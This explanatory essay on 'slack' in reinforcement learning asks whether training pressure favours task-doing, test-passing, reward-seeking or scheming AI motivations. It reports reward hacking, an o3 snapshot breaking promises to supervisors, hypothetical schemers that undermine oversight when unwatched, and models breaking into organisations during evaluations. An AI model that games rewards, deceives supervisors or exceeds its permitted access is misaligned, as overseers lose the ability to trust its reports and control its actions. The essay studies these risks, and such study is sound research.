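# Slack in training: how strongly training selects between an AI's possible motivations

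## How training shapes a model, and which motivations are in question

Selection in training is the tendency of machine learning to strengthen whatever patterns in a model led to good scores. Developers of a modern AI system choose how to score it rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and an algorithm adjusts the model in very many small steps to improve its scores. Because the developers fix only the scoring, the model may score well for reasons they never had in mind. Some researchers worry that it might pursue reward for its own sake, seek power, or behave well in training as a means to something else. Their arguments often rest on the claim that such a model would do slightly better in training than the one the developers hoped for. How strongly that claim supports their arguments depends on what training does to a model.

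### Loss, gradient and reward

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual arrangement as layers of simple processing nodes, where each weight sets the strength of one connection between nodes. Large models have billions of weights. The weights start out random, and training shapes the model's behavior only by changing them.

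Training needs a measure of failure. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model did on the training data. Write $\theta$ for the whole list of parameters and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient of $L$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter: each slope gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little and the others stayed put. Moving every parameter a small distance against its slope therefore lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient would mean running the model over all the training data before every step, which is far too expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random sample of the data instead, computes the gradient on that sample alone, and takes the step

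$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\hat g_t,$$

where $\hat g_t$ is the gradient from the sample and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then it draws a new sample and repeats. The estimate $\hat g_t$ is right on average but off at any single step, because a sample is only a sample. The formula also contains nothing about better models some distance away. It contains only the slope at the model's present position.

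Developers first apply this procedure to text. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a passage, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. After billions or trillions of examples, the result is a base model, which is very good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model completed it with George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida and assorted calendar facts.

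Reinforcement learning starts from the base model and uses grades in place of a known correct next token. The model now counts as a policy: a rule, held in the parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In the simplest case the situation is a prompt, the action is a complete response, and the two together make up one episode. Coding agents have longer episodes, with many actions before the grade arrives. The grade is the reward. It can be as crude as a 1 or a 0 for the whole response, the set-up that *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) uses. Training now tries to raise the average reward $J(\theta)$. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) takes REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for the purpose, as its starting point for explaining the methods developers use today. REINFORCE follows the gradient

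$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big],$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response that the model $\pi_\theta$ itself produced, and $r$ the reward. In words: sample a response, grade it, and shift the parameters in the direction that makes this response likelier, by an amount proportional to the grade. In practice developers usually subtract an average reward first, so that responses below the average become less likely. A response that the model never produces earns no grade and contributes nothing to the update.

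Reinforcement learning does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. Developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and the reinforcement learning stage can be fairly small. Lambert reports that DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours for this stage of training its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, though he adds that the compute used for reinforcement learning has grown dramatically since.

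### One coding assistant, four motivations

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build the tasks that train an assistant to fix bugs. They search public code repositories for a bug report and the change that resolved it, reset a copy of the repository to a point before the change, and give the model the report. At the end of the episode, the grader runs hidden tests on the model's code. These tests failed before the real fix and passed after it, and the model earns the reward if its code passes them.

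Suppose that training on many such tasks yields an assistant that nearly always passes. Its success leaves its motivation open. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, define a motivation as a pattern in the model that favours actions it expects to lead to some outcome. The word is a device for predicting behaviour, with no claim about inner experience or even about a separate component inside the network. In that thin sense, four assistants with the same test results could want four different things:

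- The task-doer wants the bug fixed in the way the user meant.
- The test-passer wants the tests to pass.
- The reward-seeker wants the grader's approval. It represents whatever grades it and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.
- The schemer wants to be deployed and to gain influence, for the sake of power or some other goal it will pursue later, and it treats a good score as the way to get there.

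When all four models are given a clear bug report and sound tests, they all write a correct fix. The grader sees only the code, so it gives them the same reward. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) compares such models to engineers at a widget company. One simply tries to make good widgets, while another wants good performance reviews, perhaps because they lead to a raise and a nicer house. Carlsmith also points out that reinforcement learning updates make highly rewarded actions more likely, but the mathematics does not determine what goals, if any, the model acquires along the way.

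The reason behind the behaviour starts to matter when conditions change. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in an environment where coins are the only gold objects. A model that wants coins and a model that wants gold things in general do equally well there. Put both somewhere with gold cupcakes that are easier to reach, and only one of them still goes for the coins. The four coding assistants come apart in a similar way:

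| Assistant | The tests are sound | One test demands a wrong answer | Nobody is grading, and there is a chance to weaken human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-doer | Fixes the bug | Fixes the bug and fails the test | Carries on with the task |
| Test-passer | Fixes the bug | Writes code that gives the wrong answer | Has no particular use for the chance |
| Reward-seeker | Fixes the bug | Gives the wrong answer if it expects the grader to count that test | Hard to predict, since there is no reward to pursue |
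| Schemer | Fixes the bug | Gives the wrong answer to protect its score | Takes the chance if it expects to get away with it |

In real training data, code sometimes passes the tests without correctly fixing the bug. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) checked 873 recorded attempts from a set that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. This figure measures how often the reward fails to distinguish a correct fix from an incorrect one. It doesn't establish the motive behind the incorrect fixes, many of which may be honest mistakes.

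Identifying a model's motive requires changing what the model believes and checking whether its behaviour follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) did this with snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through its reinforcement learning. One copy of a snapshot was trained on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prizes honesty. A second copy was trained on documents with the two preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. A model that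 followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, so the late snapshot looks much like a reward-seeker, at least on this task. These snapshots had received no safety training. The method also does not distinguish a reward-seeker from a schemer, because a schemer that is trying to get deployed also has reason to act on its beliefs about the grader.

Real models may well be messier than any of the four. Mallen and Shlegeris allow for "kludges", patchworks of narrower motivations that together produce high-scoring behaviour, such as one habit for unit tests and another for pleasing a human reader. In a follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen (2026) observes that a capable reward-seeker would have an incentive to find new and creative routes to reward as they open up. A patchwork fitted to the training tasks, by contrast, is unlikely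 to pursue a strategy unlike anything in training.

### The argument from a higher score

Arguments that training will produce one of the worrying motivations tend to share a form:

1. A model with motivation M would earn more reward in training than a model with the motivation its developers intended.
2. Training changes a model so that it earns more reward.
3. So training will produce a model with motivation M.

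Suppose M is test-passing and, to use invented numbers, one task in a hundred has a faulty test. The task-doer fails that test and averages 0.99, while the test-passer averages 1.00. Mallen and Shlegeris consider a slightly more complex case, in which the reward is the sum of the tests passed and a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the quality of the work. A competent reward-seeker then gets reward both by passing the tests and by scoring well with the reward model.

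Carlsmith sets out an argument for how training could produce a schemer. By the time a model understands that it is in training, it will probably have a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. The easiest way for SGD to close the gap may then be to turn the model into a schemer, since many different long-term goals would give it a reason to score well.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a model as a weighted mixture of several policies. It proposes that, under certain circumstances, reinforcement learning leaves the policies themselves unchanged and only shifts weight toward those that score best on the training tasks, regardless of how they behave elsewhere.

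The argument has force because training does reliably raise scores, but it proves less than it seems to. Mallen and Shlegeris note that people use it to support quite different predictions: that AIs will seek reward, that they will have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, or that they will be bundles of context-dependent habits. If all of these would score equally well, selection for higher scores cannot explain why training would produce one rather than another. It is also unclear whether the conclusion is about where unlimited training would end up or about what the next update favours. Finally, the argument covers only motivations that arise through selection on behaviour. Mallen's model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own goals, which he concedes might be the main cause of its motivations.

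Even if the premises are true, the conclusion can fail to follow because the difference in score is too small to matter. In the invented example, the two assistants earn the same reward on 99 tasks out of 100, so only the hundredth task favours one over the other. Each update is also noisy because it is based on a sample, and the model retains habits from pretraining. A small advantage might add up over many updates, or it might get lost. Carlsmith calls the room that training leaves for less-than-best performance "slack". Mallen and Shlegeris likewise treat a lower score as evidence against a motivation, but far from enough to rule it out. They expect that even dangerously capable AIs will not behave in the highest-scoring way, because no one will have optimised them that hard.

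Training may also never reach the better scorer. The first premise compares two finished models, but SGD has to get from one to the other through small changes, each of which has to look like an improvement on the current model. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection to the idea that training would turn a model into a schemer because scheming earns extra reward. A model that is one per cent of the way to scheming may earn no extra reward. He does not think the objection is decisive, because people have had the same intuition about whether eyes could evolve, and eyes did evolve.

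Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. Mallen and Shlegeris think that, during training, many current models never happened to try certain tricks that would have earned more reward. They also describe how a model that is penalised for a few crude attempts at cheating might never try anything similar again, even though a subtler version would have earned reward.

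## What unlimited training would produce and what the next update favours

A claim that training favours some motivation can mean two different things, because a model may never try the behaviour that would score best. An endpoint claim describes what training would produce if it ran without limit. A marginal claim describes which motivations the next updates would strengthen in the current model.

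In the invented coding example, the test-passer averages 1.00 and the task-doer 0.99. The endpoint claim is that enough training would leave only test-passing, while the marginal claim is that the next few updates will strengthen the influence of test-passing on this particular model. Whether the marginal claim is true depends on factors that the two averages leave out, above all how often the model already acts on each motivation.

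The argument from a higher score tends to mix claims about the next update with claims about the endpoint of unlimited training. Its second premise, that training changes a model so that it earns more reward, is safe as a claim about the next update, apart from the noise in each sample. Its conclusion is much closer to a claim about the endpoint. Actual training is a long but finite run of updates, so anyone who argues from the endpoint has to show that the run gets near it. Arguing from the next update instead requires showing that later updates keep pushing in the same direction.

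### What the convergence theorems assume

Endpoint claims have respectable mathematics behind them. A convergence theorem gives conditions under which a reinforcement learning algorithm is certain to reach the best possible policy. The simplest case is value iteration. It treats the world as a list of states with some actions available in each, and it keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,a)$, for every state $s$ and action $a$. The entry estimates the total future reward from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. Each pass recomputes the whole table:

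$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_k(s',a').$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method converges in on the order of $1/(1-\gamma)$ passes, up to a logarithmic factor, no matter how big the table is. With a discount of 0.9, 44 passes bring the error below one per cent of its starting size. But the algorithm requires every reward and every transition probability before it begins.

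Q-learning does not need that knowledge. The learner acts, sees what happens, and adjusts only the entry for the state and action it has just tried. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the conditions under which the table provably converges to the correct values with probability one. The table must be finite, the rewards must be bounded, and the learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.

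A language model cannot meet the last condition. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of a hundred tokens, and training will sample almost none of them even once. The network instead generalises from the responses that are sampled, and the table-based proofs do not cover this generalisation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the theory for tables as solid and convergence for deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, as an open problem.

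Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a guarantee of this sort would prove far too much. If learning from reward had to end in the highest-reward policy, it could force a person to become a drug addict. Suppose an enormously rewarding drug is on the other side of the world. Value iteration first assigns a high value to taking the drug, then to the places next to it, and so on until it reaches the person's location. As an invented example, let the drug be worth 100 and lie ten steps from home, with a discount of 0.9 per step. From home, the drug is worth $0.9^{10} \times 100$, or about 35, while an ordinary life with a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 10, so the best policy is to travel to the drug.

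People mostly don't do this, even though they learn from reward, because reward can't strengthen drug-taking in someone who has never taken the drug. Turner adds that a real agent won't try every action at least once, because an AI that did would quickly kill itself. He concludes that the theorems don't apply, even in spirit.

This seems right as a reply to someone who treats a convergence theorem as a forecast, but it applies less neatly to language models. If a coding assistant wrecks its sandbox, that episode ends and the developers start another, so fear of a fatal mistake isn't what limits its exploration. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner recalls that he was most comfortable thinking about physical robots at the time, and he withdraws an argument that models could not yet have thoughts about reward early in reinforcement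 learning. Pretraining gives them the concept of reward. The argument still supports a more modest claim, that a model tries what pretraining and earlier updates have made likely, and nothing forces it to try the rest.

In later discussion of the essay, Turner also doubted that "unlimited training" picks out a single endpoint. Infinite data could include a larger or smaller proportion of maze-solving, and the result might depend on whether the data or the training time goes to infinity first. An agent able to interfere with its own training could also set the learning rate to zero, which would break the theorems' assumptions. It is fair to expect anyone who discusses the limit to address these points, but they don't show that every limit is meaningless. In a small enough model, one can calculate both the limit and the next update exactly.

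### One update, worked through

Suppose a model chooses among a few options. Each option $i$ has a number $z_i$, called its logit, and the model picks it with probability

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

This rule, called softmax, gives every option some probability, however small. Raising one logit by 0.69 doubles that option's odds against any other. If option $j$ earns reward $r_j$, the average reward is $J = \sum_j \pi_j r_j$.

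To find the update, raise $z_i$ slightly and see what happens to $J$. The probability of option $i$ goes up at the rate $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$. The probabilities have to sum to one, so every other option $j$ loses at the rate $\pi_i\pi_j$. Weighting these changes by the rewards gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = \pi_i(1-\pi_i)\,r_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_i\pi_j r_j = \pi_i\,(r_i - J).$$

Each option's logit changes by the product of the learning rate, the option's probability, and its reward minus the average reward. The logit rises if the option's reward is above average, but the speed also depends on how often the model picks that option, so a rare option's logit hardly changes even when its reward is very high.

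The options can also be whole policies rather than single actions. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* applies the same mathematics to a mixture of policies. If each policy has a different motivation behind it, then $\pi_i$ is the share of motivation $i$, meaning the probability that it drives the model's behaviour on an episode.

In 2026 Edward James Young, of the research group Geodesic, used this formula in a toy model of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. The model can fail, for a reward of 0. It can try to do the task faithfully, which earns 0.8 on average because it is only able to solve 80 per cent of the tasks that way. Or it can hack, which always works and earns 1. Let the starting shares be 0.90 for failing, 0.099 for faithful work and 0.001 for the hack. The average reward is then $0.099 \times 0.8 +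 0.001 \times 1 = 0.0802$, and the first update looks like this:

| Option | Share | Reward | Reward minus average | Change in logit, per unit of learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing | 0.900 | 0 | −0.0802 | −0.0722 |
| Faithful work | 0.099 | 0.8 | 0.7198 | 0.0713 |
| Hack | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9198 | 0.0009 |

The faithful option's logit rises about 77 times as fast as the hack's. The hack has the bigger advantage over the average, but the model picks the faithful option 99 times as often, which more than outweighs the difference in advantage.

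The shares move less dramatically than the logits. With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the share of faithful work from 0.0990 to 0.1003 and that of the hack from 0.001000 to 0.001006. Both rise because the share of failing falls. Faithful work gains proportionally about twice as much, so the odds shift further in its favour, even though the hack earns more reward.

Unlimited training would produce the opposite result. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures* includes a proof that following the exact gradient in infinitely small steps forever reduces the share of every option that earns less than the best reward to zero, a result it traces to earlier work by Mei and colleagues. Here, faithful work would disappear and only the hack would remain.

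Unlimited training would therefore produce the hack, even though the first update favours faithful work. Someone who knew only one of these facts would get the other wrong. The direction can reverse without any change in the rewards. A model that has stopped failing and hacks once in a thousand attempts has an average reward of 0.8002, so faithful work now earns slightly less than average. By the formula, the hack's logit goes up by about 0.0002 per unit of learning rate, and the faithful option's goes down by the same amount. This push is hundreds of times weaker than the first push toward faithful work, so the hack may take a very long time to overtake faithful work.

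If failing still has a share of 0.90 but the other two options start with 0.05 each, the hack's logit rises about 1.3 times as fast as the faithful option's from the first update. The faithful option's logit rises faster only if the hack holds less than about 0.044 of the 0.10 they share. Young reports the same pattern over whole runs, with the policy moving toward the hack from an equal start and learning faithful work first when the hack is suppressed.

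The two claims sometimes agree, as they do in an experiment in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures*. The researchers taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters with roughly equal probability. Alice answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all labelled A, and the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on the A questions and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions labelled B. Because Alice earned more reward and started about as likely as Bob, the first update and unlimited training both favoured her, and a short run was enough for her to take over. This is good evidence that the mixture picture can describe a real network. It's weaker evidence about natural motivations, because the researchers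 built in the two characters beforehand and made the difference in reward large.

The factor of 77 applies only to the toy model. One reason is that the formula gives the average update, while a real update depends on which attempts are sampled. With eight attempts per update and a hack share of 0.001, fewer than one update in a hundred would include a hack. But a hack that is sampled early can get a large boost, and some of Young's simulated runs learned the hack from starting points where the exact gradient would have led to faithful work over the same number of steps.

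The factor also depends on the algorithm. A variant called the natural policy gradient rescales each step, and for a softmax over separate options this removes the probability from the update. Each logit then changes in proportion to its option's reward minus the average reward. This difference is 0.92 for the hack and 0.72 for faithful work, so the hack would gain on faithful work from the start. In a neural network, though, options share parameters, so an update that strengthens one can strengthen or weaken another.

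Still, there is support beyond softmax for the broader lesson that what a model learns first can differ from where it would end up. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) offers a theory in which deep reinforcement learning moves in stages from simple policies that fall well short of the best reward to complex ones that come close to it, and reports such stages in a simulated grid world. The theory is about an idealised Bayesian learner, and how it relates to SGD remains open.

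### The dispute over lower loss

Much of the argument about scheming concerns loss in general, where nobody can write down the shares as they can for the reward in a toy problem. People instead describe two algorithms in English and judge which would get the lower loss. Turner objected to this habit in the discussion under Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, writing that loss "does not constrain training that tightly".

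Turner argued that even if an algorithm sounds as if it would get a lower loss, it doesn't follow that SGD has an incentive to pick it. He had in mind someone comparing a model that predicts text with a mass of interwoven heuristics to an algorithm that, at every step, works out the whole situation and what would minimise the loss on the next token. Describing the second algorithm in English doesn't establish that the parameters can implement it, that it would have the lower loss once implemented, or that small steps from the present model lead there.

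The first of Turner's two pieces of evidence from ordinary practice is that developers stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum, to make efficient use of their computing budget. This is true but doesn't prove much, since a run can produce the motivation in question before the loss gets that low.

His other example, knowledge distillation, is better. In distillation, developers train a small model to match the probabilities that a larger model gives to all the possible answers. Turner argued that the small model can reach a substantially lower loss this way than the same network does when it trains on the data alone until it stops improving. If so, parameter settings with a lower loss existed the whole time and ordinary training did not find them, which directly contradicts the idea that SGD finds whatever has the lowest loss. The example doesn't show whether the settings that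 SGD misses tend to be the ones with worrying motivations.

He also pointed out how little the theory can guarantee. Among the best results he knew of was a proof that the error rate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would be at most 2.7 per cent in a set-up that actually achieved 2 per cent. He thought this was a fine achievement, but nowhere near precise enough to support confident reasoning about which of two imagined algorithms SGD will select.

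Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, disagreed. He replied that there is strong pressure to do well in training, because that is the point of training. He did not claim that a model has to think about how to do well in training, since a model that simply cares about the right things can also score well. He thinks SGD selects on some combination of loss and inductive bias, meaning the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions more readily than others. Nobody knows the exact trade-off between the two, so Hubinger assumes that future models will reach a certain level of performance and then asks which kind of model reaches that level most easily.

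This version of the argument is more careful than the one Turner attacked, because it doesn't require training to reach the minimum. Turner at first found it somewhat more reasonable, then decided it didn't help. He denied that anyone knows SGD selects on that combination in the sense the argument requires. He also complained that people defend a modest claim about loss and inductive bias but then use a much stronger one, that if deceptive models get lower loss, training will tend to produce them. Hubinger answered that he was responsible only for his own claims.

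Carlsmith mostly conceded in reply that the question is open. After conversations with Turner and others, he had treated it separately in the report because people disagreed so much about how far a policy's lower loss makes SGD more likely to select it. He added that the argument doesn't always favour models that think about training. Working out what the training process rewards takes computation that the model could have used for the task. This can raise the loss, which may put schemers and reward-seekers at a disadvantage to a model that simply does the task. So even if tiny differences in loss are decisive, they may not favour the schemer.

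When Hubinger said that training obviously selects for algorithms with low loss, Turner asked what that claim predicts and suggested restating it without the words "selects for". It could mean only that loss tends to fall during training, which everyone accepts but which supports no conclusion about motivations. It could also mean that training will produce the algorithm with the lowest loss, which would support such conclusions, but distillation counts against it. The softmax model offers a useful claim between these two. Given the shares and rewards, its formula predicts which options will gain on which others in the next update, and an experiment could prove that prediction wrong.

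Mallen and Shlegeris later gave a definition that also works for a real network. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training selects a pattern when the pattern gains influence. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions would differ without it. They compare predicting motivations to Bayesian inference, which starts with prior odds and adjusts them for the evidence. If a task-doer starts out 99 times as likely as a test-passer and the difference in reward multiplies the test-passer's odds by five, the task-doer is still about 20 times as likely, so the motivation that training boosts most is not necessarily the most likely one.

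The comparison with Bayes' rule is helpful, but it fails in one respect. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the same factor however unlikely the hypothesis was, while a softmax update has less effect on behaviour the model rarely tries. A hack it tries once in a thousand attempts gets roughly a hundredth of the push that a hack it tries once in ten gets.

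## What Carlsmith means by slack

In *On "slack" in training*, section 1.5 of *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses "slack" to mean how much training tolerates models that get less reward than they could. With enough slack, a motivation that earns slightly less reward than its rivals can still survive. In a low-slack regime, training pushes a model very hard toward the maximum reward, so "this model would get less reward than it could" is a strong reason not to expect that model. The same reason is weak in a high-slack regime, where training can still produce models that fall short of the maximum.

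Carlsmith imagines developers training a model to help people with science. The model might develop a general drive of curiosity, which would usually make it helpful but would sometimes lead it away from what the scientists needed. He thinks training with little slack is fairly unlikely to leave the model with that drive, unless its curiosity also gives it a reason to do what training rewards. With more slack, the drive could easily survive.

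Carlsmith defines slack relative to the reward a model could get given its abilities. A coding assistant that fails a fifth of its tasks because they are too hard for it isn't benefiting from slack. But an assistant that knows how to pass a faulty test, and instead writes correct code that fails it, gives up reward it could have gotten. It needs some slack to survive training.

Carlsmith compares a low-slack regime to an intense financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind in making profits. The people who remain are probably obsessed with profits, or perhaps with the profits their supervisors believe they are making. He compares a high-slack regime to a firm where people have martinis at lunch, work on whatever interests them, and only need to bring in some profit some of the time. An outsider can be almost certain that someone who has lasted ten years at the intense firm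 makes money for it, or appears to, but can infer much less about someone who has lasted ten years at the relaxed firm.

Carlsmith needed the idea of slack because several of his arguments depend on small differences. In one rough calculation, he supposes that a schemer uses 0.1% of its computation to work out that it should do well in training, while its simpler goal saves 0.0001% of its parameters. He thinks such differences could easily matter less than how early the developers stop training.

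Carlsmith also warns that he can't make the distinction much more precise, and that thinking in terms of slack may turn out to be misleading. One problem is that models can fall short of the best score for different reasons, as his analogies from biology show. Humans could leave more descendants than they do, and he suggests that much longer evolutionary selection might produce creatures that actively aim at this, so here the slack comes from stopping early. He also notes that many people would refuse to plug themselves into a machine that gave them constant pleasure, and suggests that the brain's reward system doesn't push them very hard to seek more reward. Turner's example of the drug on the other side of the world offers another explanation, which is that reward can't strengthen a behaviour nobody has tried. More training would remove the slack that comes from stopping early, but it might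 do nothing about untried behaviour.

### Gold coins and maximum reward

Training can't use reward to separate two motivations that earn the same reward, however strongly it selects for reward. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes slack from the variety of situations in training. In his gold coin example, wanting coins and wanting gold things in general earn the same reward as long as coins are the only gold things in training. Reducing the slack would only eliminate models that collect fewer coins, such as those that sometimes go after red things or waste time thinking before they move.

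If the developers add the easily reached gold cupcakes to training and still reward only coins, the model that wants gold things starts to lose reward. Among the models in the example, these could come out of training:

| Training environments | Little slack | Much slack |
|---|---|---|
| Coins are the only gold things | Wants coins, or wants gold things | Wants coins, wants gold things, or sometimes chases red things |
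| Gold cupcakes are sometimes easier to reach | Wants coins | Wants coins, wants gold things, or sometimes chases red things |

Carlsmith calls a goal "max reward" if pursuing it tracks reward very closely on the inputs the model receives in training. Wanting gold things is a max-reward goal when coins are the only gold things in training, but not when training also includes gold cupcakes. Wanting coins is a max-reward goal in both cases, because the developers reward getting coins. Wanting reward, whether for its own sake or as a means to something else, is also a max-reward goal in both cases. Low slack makes it likely that a model will have some max-reward goal, but doesn't determine which one.

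Training may reward a different goal from the one the developers intended. In the coding example, where one test in a hundred is faulty, training rewards passing the tests. The test-passer and the reward-seeker have max-reward goals, and so does the schemer if its extra reasoning doesn't reduce its reward. The task-doer, which is the model the developers wanted, does not have a max-reward goal because it fails the faulty test, so training can produce it only if there is some slack. If the developers repaired every test, the task-doer would have a max-reward goal too.

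Adding the cupcakes is an example of what Carlsmith calls mundane adversarial training, in which developers deliberately show the model situations where the rewarded goal and its lookalikes lead to different behaviour. This creates a reward gap where there was none, and adding more of these episodes widens it. If the cupcake appears in one episode in fifty, and the model that wants gold things earns nothing in those episodes, its average reward falls from 1.00 to 0.98. At one episode in five, the average falls to 0.80. With enough slack, a model that averages 0.98 might still survive.

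Real agents have made the gold coin mistake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. If the researchers had moved the coin around during training, running right and seeking the coin would have earned different scores.

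Adversarial examples are less useful against a reward-seeker, which ignores the cupcake and takes the coin because the coin earns reward. They also cover only situations that developers can stage. Carlsmith calls the method "mundane" to distinguish it from more speculative attempts to learn what a model would do in situations that nobody can safely show it, such as being outside human control. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the broader point that training determines a model's motivations less fully than its actions. So a developer could remove nearly all the slack in a model's score and still not know why the model scores so well.

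### Pretraining and heavier reinforcement learning

In 2023, Carlsmith guessed that pretraining leaves less slack than reinforcement learning does. He also thought developers could plausibly control the amount of slack, for example by training longer and on more data. Both guesses predate the large increase in reinforcement learning.

Information theory offers some support for the guess about pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on each token it predicts. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that this feedback carries at most 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 bits later on. A reasoning model may instead write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass or fail grade, which carries at most one bit. That is less than 0.0001 bits per token, or under one thirty-thousandth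 of the later pretraining figure. A grade carries a full bit only when the model passes half the time. If the model passes 99 tasks in 100, each grade carries about 0.08 bits on average.

These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a grader can raise them by giving partial credit. Much of the information in pretraining is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. And the amount of information doesn't measure how strongly training shapes a particular behaviour. The same essay suggests that reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow tasks in great depth. It might therefore leave little slack in how a model writes code while barely affecting the rest of its behaviour.

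There is also much more reinforcement learning now. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord attributes the impressive early gains of reasoning models partly to the fact that very little reinforcement learning had been used before. By February 2026, the software company Cursor had gone much further than DeepSeek did with R1. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and used more computing power after pretraining than during it.

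Cursor's decision supports Carlsmith's view that developers can control slack, at least by choosing how long to train. It also makes his comparison between the two stages less reliable, because he was guessing about a much lighter kind of reinforcement learning. But using twenty times the computing power doesn't necessarily make the pressure twenty times stronger, since developers may spend some of it on longer episodes, in which the model generates many more tokens before each grade.

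*We need to RL less*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, claims that developers now train so hard on programming and other skills that no slack remains, and that this is why some models cheat to get a good score. Its main evidence is a set of incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organisations during evaluations. In one of these, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

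The post is probably right that reinforcement learning encouraged this behaviour, but the incidents are poor evidence that slack has disappeared. The post explains that developers like to train on tasks that a model usually fails on one attempt but passes at least once in 64. If honest work succeeds once in 64 attempts and a cheat always works, honest work earns an average reward of about 0.016. The reward gap is then 0.98, nearly a hundred times the gap of 0.01 in the coding example. Even training with a fair amount of slack could favour cheating under those conditions. The post proposes easier tasks, which a model passes about once in four attempts, but that would only reduce the gap to 0.75. Closing the loopholes that allow cheating, which the post also recommends, would reduce it far more.

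Widespread score-chasing also doesn't mean that training has given models a single goal. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to look as if they have succeeded, sometimes at the expense of other aims. It attributes much of this behaviour, perhaps most, to a patchwork of motivations that do well in training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that such a patchwork could earn the maximum reward if it had the right mix of motivations, so even training with no slack might produce one.

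### Whether less slack would be better

Carlsmith leans toward wanting less slack, because developers could then be more confident about what sort of model they will get. He thinks relying on slack for safety looks like wishful thinking. For example, human raters sometimes reward dishonest or manipulative answers, and some people hope that models will turn out honest anyway. Slack would allow an honest model, but it would also allow many other models that fall short of the maximum reward, so it gives no reason to expect the honest one.

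This is a good reason not to count on slack, but a weaker reason to eliminate it. With faulty tests, training without slack would rule out the task-doer and leave the test-passer, the reward-seeker and the schemer. Developers could be confident that their model would score well in training, but they would have removed the one motivation they wanted. Confidence still has some value, since developers who expect a bad outcome can prepare for it. But they would not know which of the three remaining motivations to prepare for, and a schemer is much more dangerous than a test-passer.

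*We need to RL less* recommends the opposite policy, that developers give up the last few per cent of improvement, which would leave "space for goodness". A commenter objects that people will not readily give up a model as persistent as Anthropic's Fable. When asked to explain an obscure video game mechanic, Fable found no explanation online, so it downloaded the game's decompiled source code and worked out the answer from that.

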